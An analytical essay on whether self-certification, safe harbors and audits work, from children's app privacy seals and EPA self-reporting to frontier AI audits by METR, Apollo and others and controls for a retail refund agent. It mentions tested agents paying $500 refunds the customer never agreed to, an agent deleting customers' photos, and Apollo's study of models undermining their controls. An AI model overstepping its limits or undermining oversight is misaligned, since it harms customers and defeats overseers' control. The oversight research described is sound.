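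Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 of the most popular free Android apps for children. The developers had all promised to comply with COPPA, because Google required this before listing an app in its family section. The researchers ran each app for ten minutes while software tapped and swiped at random. A modified Android recorded which data the app read, and a second tool recorded where the app sent it. Random taps can't supply a parent's consent, so an app that sent out the phone's location during the test would probably also send it when a child used the app.

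About 57% of the apps potentially violated the law. The researchers then found 237 apps that a safe harbor program had certified. They did not calculate an overall violation rate for this group, but they reported most of the separate problems.

| Share of apps that | All 5,855 apps | 237 certified apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent location or contact data without consent | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Sent GPS coordinates | 3.1% | 3.4% |
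| Sent an email address | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Sent the name or address of the Wi-Fi network | 3.0% | 6.3% |
| Sent identifiers to services whose terms ban use in children's apps | 18.8% | 32.9% |
| Sent identifiers or other personal data unencrypted | 40.0% | 32.5% |

The certified apps did somewhat better than the others on encryption, about the same on GPS coordinates and email addresses, and worse on the rest. Reyes and colleagues concluded that the certified apps did not behave appreciably better than the others and might behave worse.

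Results differed widely between certifiers. Of the 24 certified apps that sent location or contact data, TRUSTe had certified ten and another program, PRIVO, seven. The sample included only 24 TRUSTe apps, from seven companies, so a few careless developers could have produced much of TRUSTe's result. Two other programs, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU) and the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), had only two such apps between them out of 109 (1.8%). That is lower than the rate for all the apps, but the numbers are too small to prove that these programs were stricter.

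The researchers called their findings potential violations because COPPA has exemptions that an automated test cannot assess, and a regulator would need to examine each case before concluding that a company had broken the law. The test probably missed some violations too, since random tapping missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found. The sample of certified apps may be unrepresentative because only two of the seven programs published lists of members, and the researchers had to find the other certified apps by searching for seals and privacy policies.

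The study also compared apps at a single point in time, so it can't show what the certified apps would have done without certification. Developers with complicated apps and many advertising partners may have had more reason to seek a certificate. If so, the programs could have improved those apps and still left them worse than average.

Companies and their lawyers disputed some of the findings. Nazerian (2018) reports in *Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think* that the classroom app ClassDojo had shared location data only from the parts of its app that parents and teachers use. Emily Tabatabai, a privacy lawyer, pointed out that a children's app can sometimes lawfully use a service whose terms say it is not directed to children. Her objection weakens the 32.9% figure in particular.

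According to Tabatabai, certification programs rely partly on privacy policies and on companies' answers to questionnaires, and may lack the technology to see what an app does or where outside code in it sends data. The head of one program, iKeepSafe, confirmed that it used self-reported information but said it also did a technical security review. A company that fell short got time to fix the problem before losing its seal. A developer could therefore answer every question honestly and still fail to comply, because it didn't know what an advertising company's code was doing inside its app. Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations happened this way.

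### How the FTC changed the program

In August 2021, about two decades after the rule took effect, the FTC removed a program, Aristotle, from its approved list for the first time (Bloomberg Law's *Aristotle Loses FTC Approval for Children’s Privacy Compliance* (2021) dates the announcement to August 4). The FTC had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members enough, and found its response inadequate. Aristotle withdrew before the agency could revoke its approval. The 2018 study had little chance of detecting this problem because it found only one app with Aristotle's certificate.

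In April 2025 the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened supervision of the remaining programs. Each must now publish a list of the websites and services it has certified. It must also send the FTC an annual report that names its members and those that left, describes each disciplinary action, and includes copies of relevant complaints. Every three years it must explain what technology it uses to assess members. Programs must review members' security practices as well as their privacy practices.

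Some programs welcomed the changes. PRIVO said it had called for more transparency for years, and BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* notes that CARU, which it runs, already reviewed members' security. But kidSAFE told the FTC that comprehensive security reviews were beyond the safe harbor programs' competence and would force them to raise their fees. ESRB objected that the rule would turn programs into "data security system auditors". The FTC replied that small companies should cost less to review.

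The agency rejected some stronger measures. It did not set minimum standards for the tools that programs use, because technology changes, so the rule doesn't require a program to run each app and record where its data goes, as the researchers did in 2018. Nor did the agency require programs to publish their assessments of members, because it feared that this would discourage them from identifying problems. The public lists should at least make it easier for outsiders to repeat the 2018 test on a proper sample.

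### Privacy seals and adverse selection

Certification can also attract the wrong applicants. Suppose a privacy seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous retailer gains little from it because customers already trust the retailer, but an unknown website that sells its users' email addresses might gain $50,000 from extra sign-ups. If the certifier mostly takes applicants' word, the website has more reason to apply than the retailer. With careful checks, the website would have to stop selling addresses to qualify, and might not bother.

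Economists call this adverse selection. It happens when one side of a deal knows something the other can't see, and the people with the worst hidden qualities are the most eager to take part. The usual example is insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to make a claim.

Benjamin Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect in website seals. (Edelman is an economist, and not the Edelman who studied how courts treat employers' anti-discrimination policies.) A seal is useful evidence only if

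`P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)`

A seal should increase a customer's trust in a website only if trustworthy websites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Otherwise, seeing the seal should lower the customer's trust or leave it unchanged.

Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. For example, it gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed programs on isolated computers to look for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular websites, 924 had TRUSTe's seal, and 50 of those (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of websites without the seal.

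The difference remained after Edelman controlled for the websites' popularity and whether they were commercial. It also remained among websites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail an automated test. But its size depends on which websites are included. Of all 1,554 websites on TRUSTe's member list in January 2006, 3.4% were untrustworthy.

TRUSTe's procedures made adverse selection likely. Websites certified their own practices, and TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, but it had not required any member to change its practices as a result. One certified website, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers. A tester who gave it an email address received 485 messages a week. Its privacy policy disclosed that it could share addresses with other companies, which is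 probably the practice users would object to most.

SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe certified privacy practices and had no rule against sending huge amounts of email, so it could certify a website with a bad SiteAdvisor rating without breaking its own rules. But a customer who sees a seal on a registration page is unlikely to know what the rules leave out. TRUSTe's own terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Edelman, who used SiteAdvisor's ratings as the measure of trustworthiness, served on the company's advisory board.

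Later cases raised doubts about whether TRUSTe followed its own procedures. Nazerian reports that TRUSTe settled FTC charges in 2014 over whether it had recertified companies every year, as its website claimed. In 2017 it settled with New York's attorney general over its failure to prevent illegal tracking on popular children's websites.

Users should eventually stop valuing a seal that gives them so little information, but Edelman suggests that it can survive because they learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were mostly reputable, which made the seal attractive to others. None of its 28 members in January 1998 had a bad SiteAdvisor rating when Edelman checked, compared with 1.8% of its members from January 2000 and 3.4% from January 2006. Edelman applied then-current ratings to old member lists, so these figures don't account for websites that changed their behavior in the meantime.

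BBBOnLine, a competing seal from the Better Business Bureau, had stricter entry requirements. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 websites in the sample, about 1%, were untrustworthy. This looks much better than TRUSTe's result, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. Among websites with sign-up forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine was in the opposite direction, though it was also statistically unreliable. The program had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new ones.

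Voluntary guidelines for privacy policies also had limited influence. In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (2016), Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, a law professor at New York University, compared 261 companies' policies with such guidelines. Many policies fell well short, and the policies' contents varied with the market a company served. This suggests that companies paid more attention to their customers and business models than to the guidelines. The study covers only the text of the policies, so it cannot show how companies handled the data.

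### Companies that reported their own pollution

In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy, which lets a company that finds a violation through its own checks avoid some or all of the usual penalty. The company must report the violation within 21 days of finding it, normally fix it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it will not recommend criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities used it between 1997 and 2003, for problems that ranged from missing paperwork to illegal shipments of hazardous waste.

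Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested whether these facilities had fewer accidents afterward. They counted unplanned releases of toxic chemicals, such as from a ruptured tank, because regular checks of equipment and staff training should prevent some of them. They matched each facility that reported a violation with others in the same industry that had reported none but had the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The full matched sample contained 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had reported violations. They then compared how the two groups changed over time.

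| Change after reporting a violation, relative to similar facilities | Accidental releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Facilities with clean records | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Facilities with recent violations | 7% fewer, could be chance | No reliable change |

The overall reduction amounts to about one fewer accident every three years at a facility that used to have 1.7 a year. Nearly all the reliable evidence of improvement comes from facilities with clean records, which regulators had not cited for a violation that year or in the previous two. The difference between these and facilities with poor compliance records falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The study found no good evidence that self-reporting works at those poorly complying facilities, but it doesn't prove that self-reporting fails there.

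Toffel and Short explain the results with signaling theory, which is closely related to adverse selection. A signal separates good companies from bad ones only if copying it isn't worthwhile for the bad ones. Any website could afford TRUSTe's fee. Admitting a violation is riskier, especially for a company with a lot to hide, because it might bring an inspector who finds something worse. The signal was still imperfect, since companies that complied poorly reported violations too. Regulators seem to have allowed for this by reducing inspections only at facilities with clean records.

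This comparison is much stronger than the one between certified and uncertified apps because it follows the same facilities before and after. Accident trends in the two groups were also similar in the years before anyone reported a violation. But facilities chose whether to report. A plant that had just hired a better safety manager might both report an old violation and have fewer accidents, even if the Audit Policy had no effect. The facilities also supplied their own accident figures.

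The journal version, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), reports that facilities that disclosed violations also improved their compliance with regulations. It concludes that the relief they received from enforcement was warranted.

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by the same researchers, examined what makes companies keep such commitments, using facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Poor compliers were again less likely to follow through.

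Those findings may seem contradictory, since inspections are also a kind of pressure. One explanation is that a manager who volunteers to check for leaks already wants to find them, and regular inspections keep other priorities from crowding out the work. A manager who signs up to escape a threatened fine has less reason to continue once the threat has passed. Regulators may also have threatened companies that were already less cooperative, in which case the threat did not cause the poor results.

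### Ohio's defense for companies that suffer a data breach

Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives companies an affirmative defense when hackers steal personal data. Suppose a thief copies the retailer's customer records and the customers sue. Even if they prove negligence, the retailer can defeat the claim by proving three things:

- It had a written cybersecurity program with administrative, technical and physical safeguards.
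- It complied with that program.
- The program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or, for a company that federal health privacy law covers, that law's security rules.

The program has to suit the company's size, the sensitivity of its data and its resources, so a small shop does not need the same program as a bank.

Ohio's defense is harder to earn with paperwork alone because a company must also follow its program. If the retailer's program required staff to install urgent security updates within 30 days, and the thief got in through a flaw that an update ignored for a year would have fixed, the retailer would struggle to show it had complied. But no agency reviews the program beforehand. The NIST framework also describes goals more than exact measures, so each side would probably hire an expert to argue whether the program reasonably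 conformed to it.

A company that could win that argument might well have won the negligence case anyway by showing that it took reasonable care. The defense matters most when a court might have required more than the framework does. It doesn't cover claims for breach of contract, and it applies only when someone gains unauthorized access to data and acquires it. It would therefore not have helped the retailer whose agent deleted customers' photos.

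Other states have copied the idea, but the protection varies. Utah in 2021 and Iowa in 2023 created similar affirmative defenses. Utah's does not protect a company that knew about a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut in 2021 and Texas in 2025 protected companies with qualifying programs only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses. The Texas law covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Tennessee went further in 2024, limiting class actions over cyberattacks to cases of gross negligence or worse without requiring companies to have a security program.

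Florida's legislature passed a safe harbor in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it. He objected in part that broad protection for companies that only substantially complied with a standard could leave consumers' data less secure.

No published study appears to have tested whether Ohio's law reduced data breaches, and no company appears to have won a reported case by using the defense. Many data breach cases settle or end early because customers can't show that they lost anything, so courts may rarely reach the defense. The law's effect on breaches is also hard to measure because Ohio has no general rule that companies must report them to the state. The law may have encouraged some companies to improve their security, but this is still a guess after eight years.

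### Why the pollution program did better

Only one program has good evidence of improvement, so nobody can be sure which of its features mattered. The studies also differed in design. Toffel and Short measured change over time, while the tests of apps and websites compared certified companies with others at one moment. Still, some differences between the programs probably help explain the results.

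The EPA rewarded companies for finding and fixing a specific problem. An inspector can visit a factory and see whether it has installed the missing pollution control equipment. TRUSTe mostly rewarded websites for describing themselves, and the children's privacy programs relied partly on questionnaires. Certifiers could have tested the products directly, since Reyes and colleagues could check about 1,000 apps a day with eight phones.

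Government inspectors also continued to visit factories that had reported violations, though less often if their records were clean. In the children's privacy program, the certifier's discipline largely replaced federal enforcement, and the FTC first removed a certifier after about 20 years. The 2010 finding about close surveillance and the fall in data breaches that Grindal found under New York's powerful financial regulator both suggest that this difference in government oversight matters.

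The EPA's protection was also narrower. It reduced government penalties for violations that a company had found and fixed, but it excluded serious harm and repeat offenses. A factory therefore still had good reason to prevent a major accident, an incentive that a full liability shield weakens.

Strict conditions reduce participation. BBBOnLine's careful reviews kept its membership to a few hundred, while TRUSTe had more than a thousand members. The EPA's program seems to have worked best at facilities that were already fairly well run, so it could not replace enforcement against the others. An AI safe harbor that followed the same pattern would mostly help already careful developers improve.

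A similar bargain for the refund agent would start with the retailer searching its own logs for refunds above $200 and for deleted records. If it found any, it would report them to a regulator within 21 days, restore what customers had lost, and fix the tool within 60 days. In return, the regulator would reduce the fine, but customers could still sue and inspectors could still test the agent.

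## Who checks a declaration, and who pays the checker

A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can usually hire a different auditor next year. Auditors know this, so they have a reason to overlook problems even if no client asks them to. TRUSTe faced similar pressure when it sold privacy seals to the websites it certified.

Suppose the retailer wants a certificate that its refund agent stays within its declared limits, and two auditors each charge $20,000. One tries hundreds of ways to get around the refund cap, and the other reads the policy and interviews a manager. If customers can't tell the two certificates apart, the retailer has little reason to choose the auditor more likely to fail the agent.

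### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The two-year experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued to pick and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

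- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The repeat readings put the true figure at 59%, so auditors had passed at least 88% of the violators. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

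Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, they would have passed about 18% of violators. In the earlier model of safety spending, faking compliance cost less than complying once the checker passed more than about 39% of violators, so a change of this size could make complying cheaper. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives, rather than a lack of skill, caused the earlier false readings.

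Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of punishment by the regulator. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator read them and could punish the plants.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The experiment also concerned a quantity that a second engineer could measure again. But two competent experts might honestly disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, and a repeat check would not always show who was right.

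### A proposal for auditing AI companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts use confidential information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions, because testing a released model would miss the risks these create.

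The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 2 requires more confidential information and a broader view of the company. Auditors take less on trust at level 3 and less still at level 4, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organizationally infeasible for now.

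The access auditors need depends on the level of the audit. It can include a model's internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance records and interviews with staff. For the retailer's ban on deleting records, a low-level audit might involve only reading the developer's test summary. At a higher level, the auditor would run new tests, inspect the delete function's permissions and ask engineers about failures missing from the summary.

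Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting auditors' independence through disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. They also want a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation, and they urge research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several contributors work for groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and could benefit from greater demand for audits.

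Like Illinois SB 3444, the proposal includes a safe harbor, but a much narrower one. It would protect good-faith safety research and auditing if auditors follow established best practices, and it should not create a "liability gap". A company could then let auditors look for failures with less fear that the audit itself would create legal trouble. Lawmakers could also borrow a condition from the EPA's pollution program and lower a company's penalties only if it reports and fixes what the auditors find. None of these protections should limit victims' claims, because otherwise an audit could become a new liability shield.

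### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work on those terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. From 2028, Illinois will require a more conventional annual audit.

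| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies access and computing | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs | The developer hires the auditor; payment cannot depend on the result |
| What the checker sees | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk staff do | Selected models, records and employees, depending on the assessor | Evidence of whether the developer follows its safety framework |
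| Who can redact | Anthropic, within narrow categories under its October terms | OpenAI, for confidential information | The developer |
| Who publishes | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | The assessors, with restrictions that vary | The developer, within 30 days of receiving the report |

#### METR at Anthropic

Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It can require redactions only in categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

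The first major report to come from this access, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. The work began in August, so older terms may still have applied, but neither METR nor Anthropic explains the difference in its account.

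METR also checked one of Anthropic's own declared limits, an early warning threshold for automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only Anthropic's published documents would have had far less evidence to challenge the company on that point.

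Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research center it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that financial auditors would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

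Refusing a fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on Anthropic for access. An evaluator that published a damaging report could lose the chance to write another. METR would at least survive financially, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, did not depend on the plants they audited for their next assignment.

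#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI gives each assessor a different task. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful outputs. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, but calls all four assessors good choices.

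Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could detect such attempts from the models' reasoning. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

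The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are also restrictive. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. They will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. But Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

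Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a similar complaint from Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, that assessors cannot read internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

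Researchers at Nightingale also said that the limits could leave Apollo without a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). An inconclusive report would still be useful if it explained which missing evidence prevented a conclusion. But it would be misleading for OpenAI to later cite the assessment as proof that its safeguards worked.

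Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. That is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But users might keep relying on a false declaration during the delay, so assessors need a fixed deadline after which they can publish even if the company hasn't fixed the problem.

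#### The Illinois audits

Illinois requires the check, so a developer cannot end it after a bad result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor must sign a report covering the methods used, any conflicts of interest, and the developer's compliance and internal controls.

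But the developer still chooses the auditor. The ban on paying by results prevents a bonus for a clean report, yet an auditor can expect to lose next year's contract after a critical one. Illinois could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a fund that developers finance. The state also receives only the redacted report, which makes it harder for officials to check the auditor's work.

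### What software can check in an agent's logs

Checking much of an agent's declaration does not require this kind of expert access. If the agent's software records every action, a short program can compare each record with the declared limits. For the refund agent, this program could run every night at almost no cost.

| Declared limit | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
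| Refunds of at most $200 | Whether refunds on any order add up to more than $200 | Whether store credit should count as a refund |
| No deletion of customer records | Whether any record has disappeared or become blank since yesterday | Whether the agent has another way to destroy data |
| Employee approval for outside email | Whether each message has an approval dated before it was sent | Whether the employee had enough time and information to decide |

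The program's check is only as reliable as the agent's log, which might omit an action because of a bug or because somebody edited it. A better check compares the log with a second record that the agent's software doesn't control. If the log lists 4,000 refunds in a month and the payment company lists 4,012, the auditor should start with the missing 12, even if every refund in the log is below $200.

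A clean log also doesn't prove that a limit works, because perhaps no customer tried to get around it, so the auditor has to plant forbidden requests without warning the retailer. If 300 varied attempts all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed. That would be reassuring if the risk were a $10 overpayment, but not if the agent could delete the whole customer database. In that case, an engineer should confirm that the agent lacks permission to delete it.

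Software can help with some of the harder questions. It can measure how long employees take to approve messages and flag anyone who approves 50 in a minute. It can also run the description-code checker whenever a supplier updates a tool. But a person still has to decide whether an unusual result is a problem and whether the declaration left out the most dangerous thing the agent can do.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar division. They would monitor fast-changing parts of a system automatically, review major changes and serious incidents as they occur, and periodically examine slower-moving matters such as safety culture. An audit's conclusions would expire once its assumptions no longer held. If the retailer's certificate assumed that the payment tool could issue only refunds, it would lapse on the day the supplier let the tool issue store credit as well.

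Agents that work inside AI companies need such checks too. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators examine how developers monitor and restrict their internal agents, and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intended (alignment). It calls for continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every quarter. Evaluators can fairly easily compare permissions with logs, but assessing alignment requires much more interpretation.

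### Cost, confidentiality and the shortage of auditors

Expert audits take a lot of skilled time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, including about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year's work for one person. If a specialist costs $500,000 a year, the study would cost about $265,000, or 0.05% of revenue for a developer just above Illinois's $500 million threshold. A full audit would cover many more questions and take up the developer's own staff time, but companies of that size could probably afford it. A small retailer could not afford one and would have to rely mostly on automatic checks and on audits of its supplier.

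Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. In November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 to provide the unredacted version because the missing information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Evaluators can also be attacked. METR has disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

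Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. An AI company could show its most sensitive documents to a few auditors on its own premises, and give the full report to its board and sometimes to a regulator. This protects secrets, but the public still has to trust whoever saw the evidence. A second auditor with the same access could repeat part of the work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and the underlying data would not have to be published.

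Too few people may be qualified to check declarations. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and assigning auditors at random achieves little if only two or three groups can do the job. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several tiers and specialties, so that less experienced auditors could take on narrower tasks. Where one group lacks the expertise, several could work together.

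Repeat checks need far fewer people than full audits. Suppose auditors examine 100 companies' agent declarations and wrongly pass ten of them. A regulator that re-examined 20 at random would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the ten. If auditors did not know which cases the regulator would choose, they would have a reason to be careful with all of them, as long as the regulator could make a false report more costly than a lost client.

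## How to write a declaration that stays substantive

An auditor can test a $200 refund limit but has little to check in a promise to use "appropriate safeguards". Suppose the retailer's published declaration is one sentence: "The agent uses appropriate safeguards and refunds at most $200 per transaction." The refund tool rejects larger payments, so the declaration is true and partly enforced. But it doesn't cap total refunds, so the agent could still lose the retailer a lot of money over many transactions.

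### Five refunds on one order

The retailer also sells goods for independent sellers and takes refunds for those goods out of the sellers' balances. A customer buys a $1,000 camera from one of them and makes five separate complaints, including a scratched lens, a missing strap and a late delivery. The agent refunds $200 each time, so the customer keeps the camera and gets back the full $1,000, even though every payment was within the limit. The seller can't rely on "appropriate safeguards" either, because the retailer never promised any particular safeguard.

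This can happen without a clever customer, because a model may treat a limit as an amount it is free to offer. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose refund tool rejected any payment above $500. A simulated customer asked for $1,200, and the right response was to pay nothing and pass the request to a person. In 60 runs with six models, no agent paid more than $500, though an agent tried to in only one run. But in nine runs the agent paid $500 even though the customer had not agreed to accept the smaller amount. When the tool had no limit, the agent made a refund in 54 of 60 runs. Stettler and colleagues work for Skilder, which sells the control system they tested, and they used a simulated version of it.

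To stop repeated refunds, the retailer needs a rule that accounts for what the agent has already done. *Sapien* (2026), a proposal for writing such rules, calls them stateful. In its example, a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. A rule that only restricts the agent to two tools, one for listing transactions and one for sending money, still lets it send any amount to anyone. A stateful rule makes the agent list the transactions first, then lets it pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

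### The rewritten declaration

The table compares the retailer's one-sentence declaration with a version that covers all three of its limits. The last column shows how much support each change has.

| | Weak version | Rewritten version | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | None | No customer gets back more than $200 on an order unless an employee agrees | Proposal |
| Refunds | At most $200 per transaction | At most $200 in total per order and $6,000 a day for all orders; the refund tool rejects anything above either limit | Agent tests support enforcement in the tool; the daily limit is a proposal |
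| Customer records | "Appropriate safeguards" | The agent's database login cannot delete records or overwrite names, addresses or photos | Agent tests |
| Outside email | "Appropriate safeguards" | The mail system fills in and sends delivery notices, and holds everything else until an employee releases it | Experiments on approval prompts |
| Owner | None | The head of payments, by name, must approve any looser limit | Indirect evidence from employers' diversity programs |
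| Tests | None | Every month, someone who did not build the agent tries to break each rule | Indirect evidence from pollution audits |
| Log | None | The software records every request, refusal and approval, and checks refunds against the payment company's records each night | Proposal |
| Stop procedure | None | The refund tool switches off at the daily limit or after 20 refusals in an hour, and alerts the owner, who alone can restart it | One well-documented failure |
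| Expiry | None | The agent loses its refund tool after six months, or when the model, the prompt or a tool changes, until every test passes | Proposal, supported by the same failure |

The strongest case is for enforcing rules in software. In another of Stettler and colleagues' tests, the company's policy allowed a refund only after the customer had declined a longer subscription and then a service credit. When agents had only the written policy, they paid too early in 5 to 18 of 30 runs, depending on how they received their tools. When software checked the order of the steps, they never paid too early in 60 runs. The software refused a payment in 20 of those runs. The agent went on to make a valid refund in 14 of them but not in the other six, so the retailer needs an employee to pick up requests that the agent abandons.

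The daily limit protects against tricks that nobody anticipated when setting the other limits, such as a customer splitting one purchase into five orders to get around the order limit. If the agent normally makes about 130 refunds a day averaging $30, it pays out roughly $4,000, so a limit of $6,000 leaves room for a busy day. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a similar control. After each action, an outside monitor adds up what the agent has used and halts it once the total passes a threshold. A monitor that checks afterward can let one last payment go over the limit, so the refund tool should check that the total, including the new refund, is within the limit before it pays.

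Each rule needs its own test. For refunds, the tester could ask for $201, then for $150 twice on the same order, and then for two $150 refunds at the same moment, in case the tool approves both before it records either. For customer records, the tester could ask the agent to replace a test customer's address with blanks. For email, the tester could use an outside address that closely resembles an employee's.

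The owner's main job is to stop limits from loosening unnoticed. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions. Under its rules, however, an agent with several policies can act if any one of them allows the action. This is useful when each policy covers a different supplier, but if the retailer added a $500 limit for the holidays and forgot to remove it, the agent could refund $500 in March even though the $200 rule was still in force. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that supervises US brokers, includes a question for firms about whether they use automated controls to promptly reverse temporary limit increases. The retailer could give each temporary limit an end date that the software enforces.

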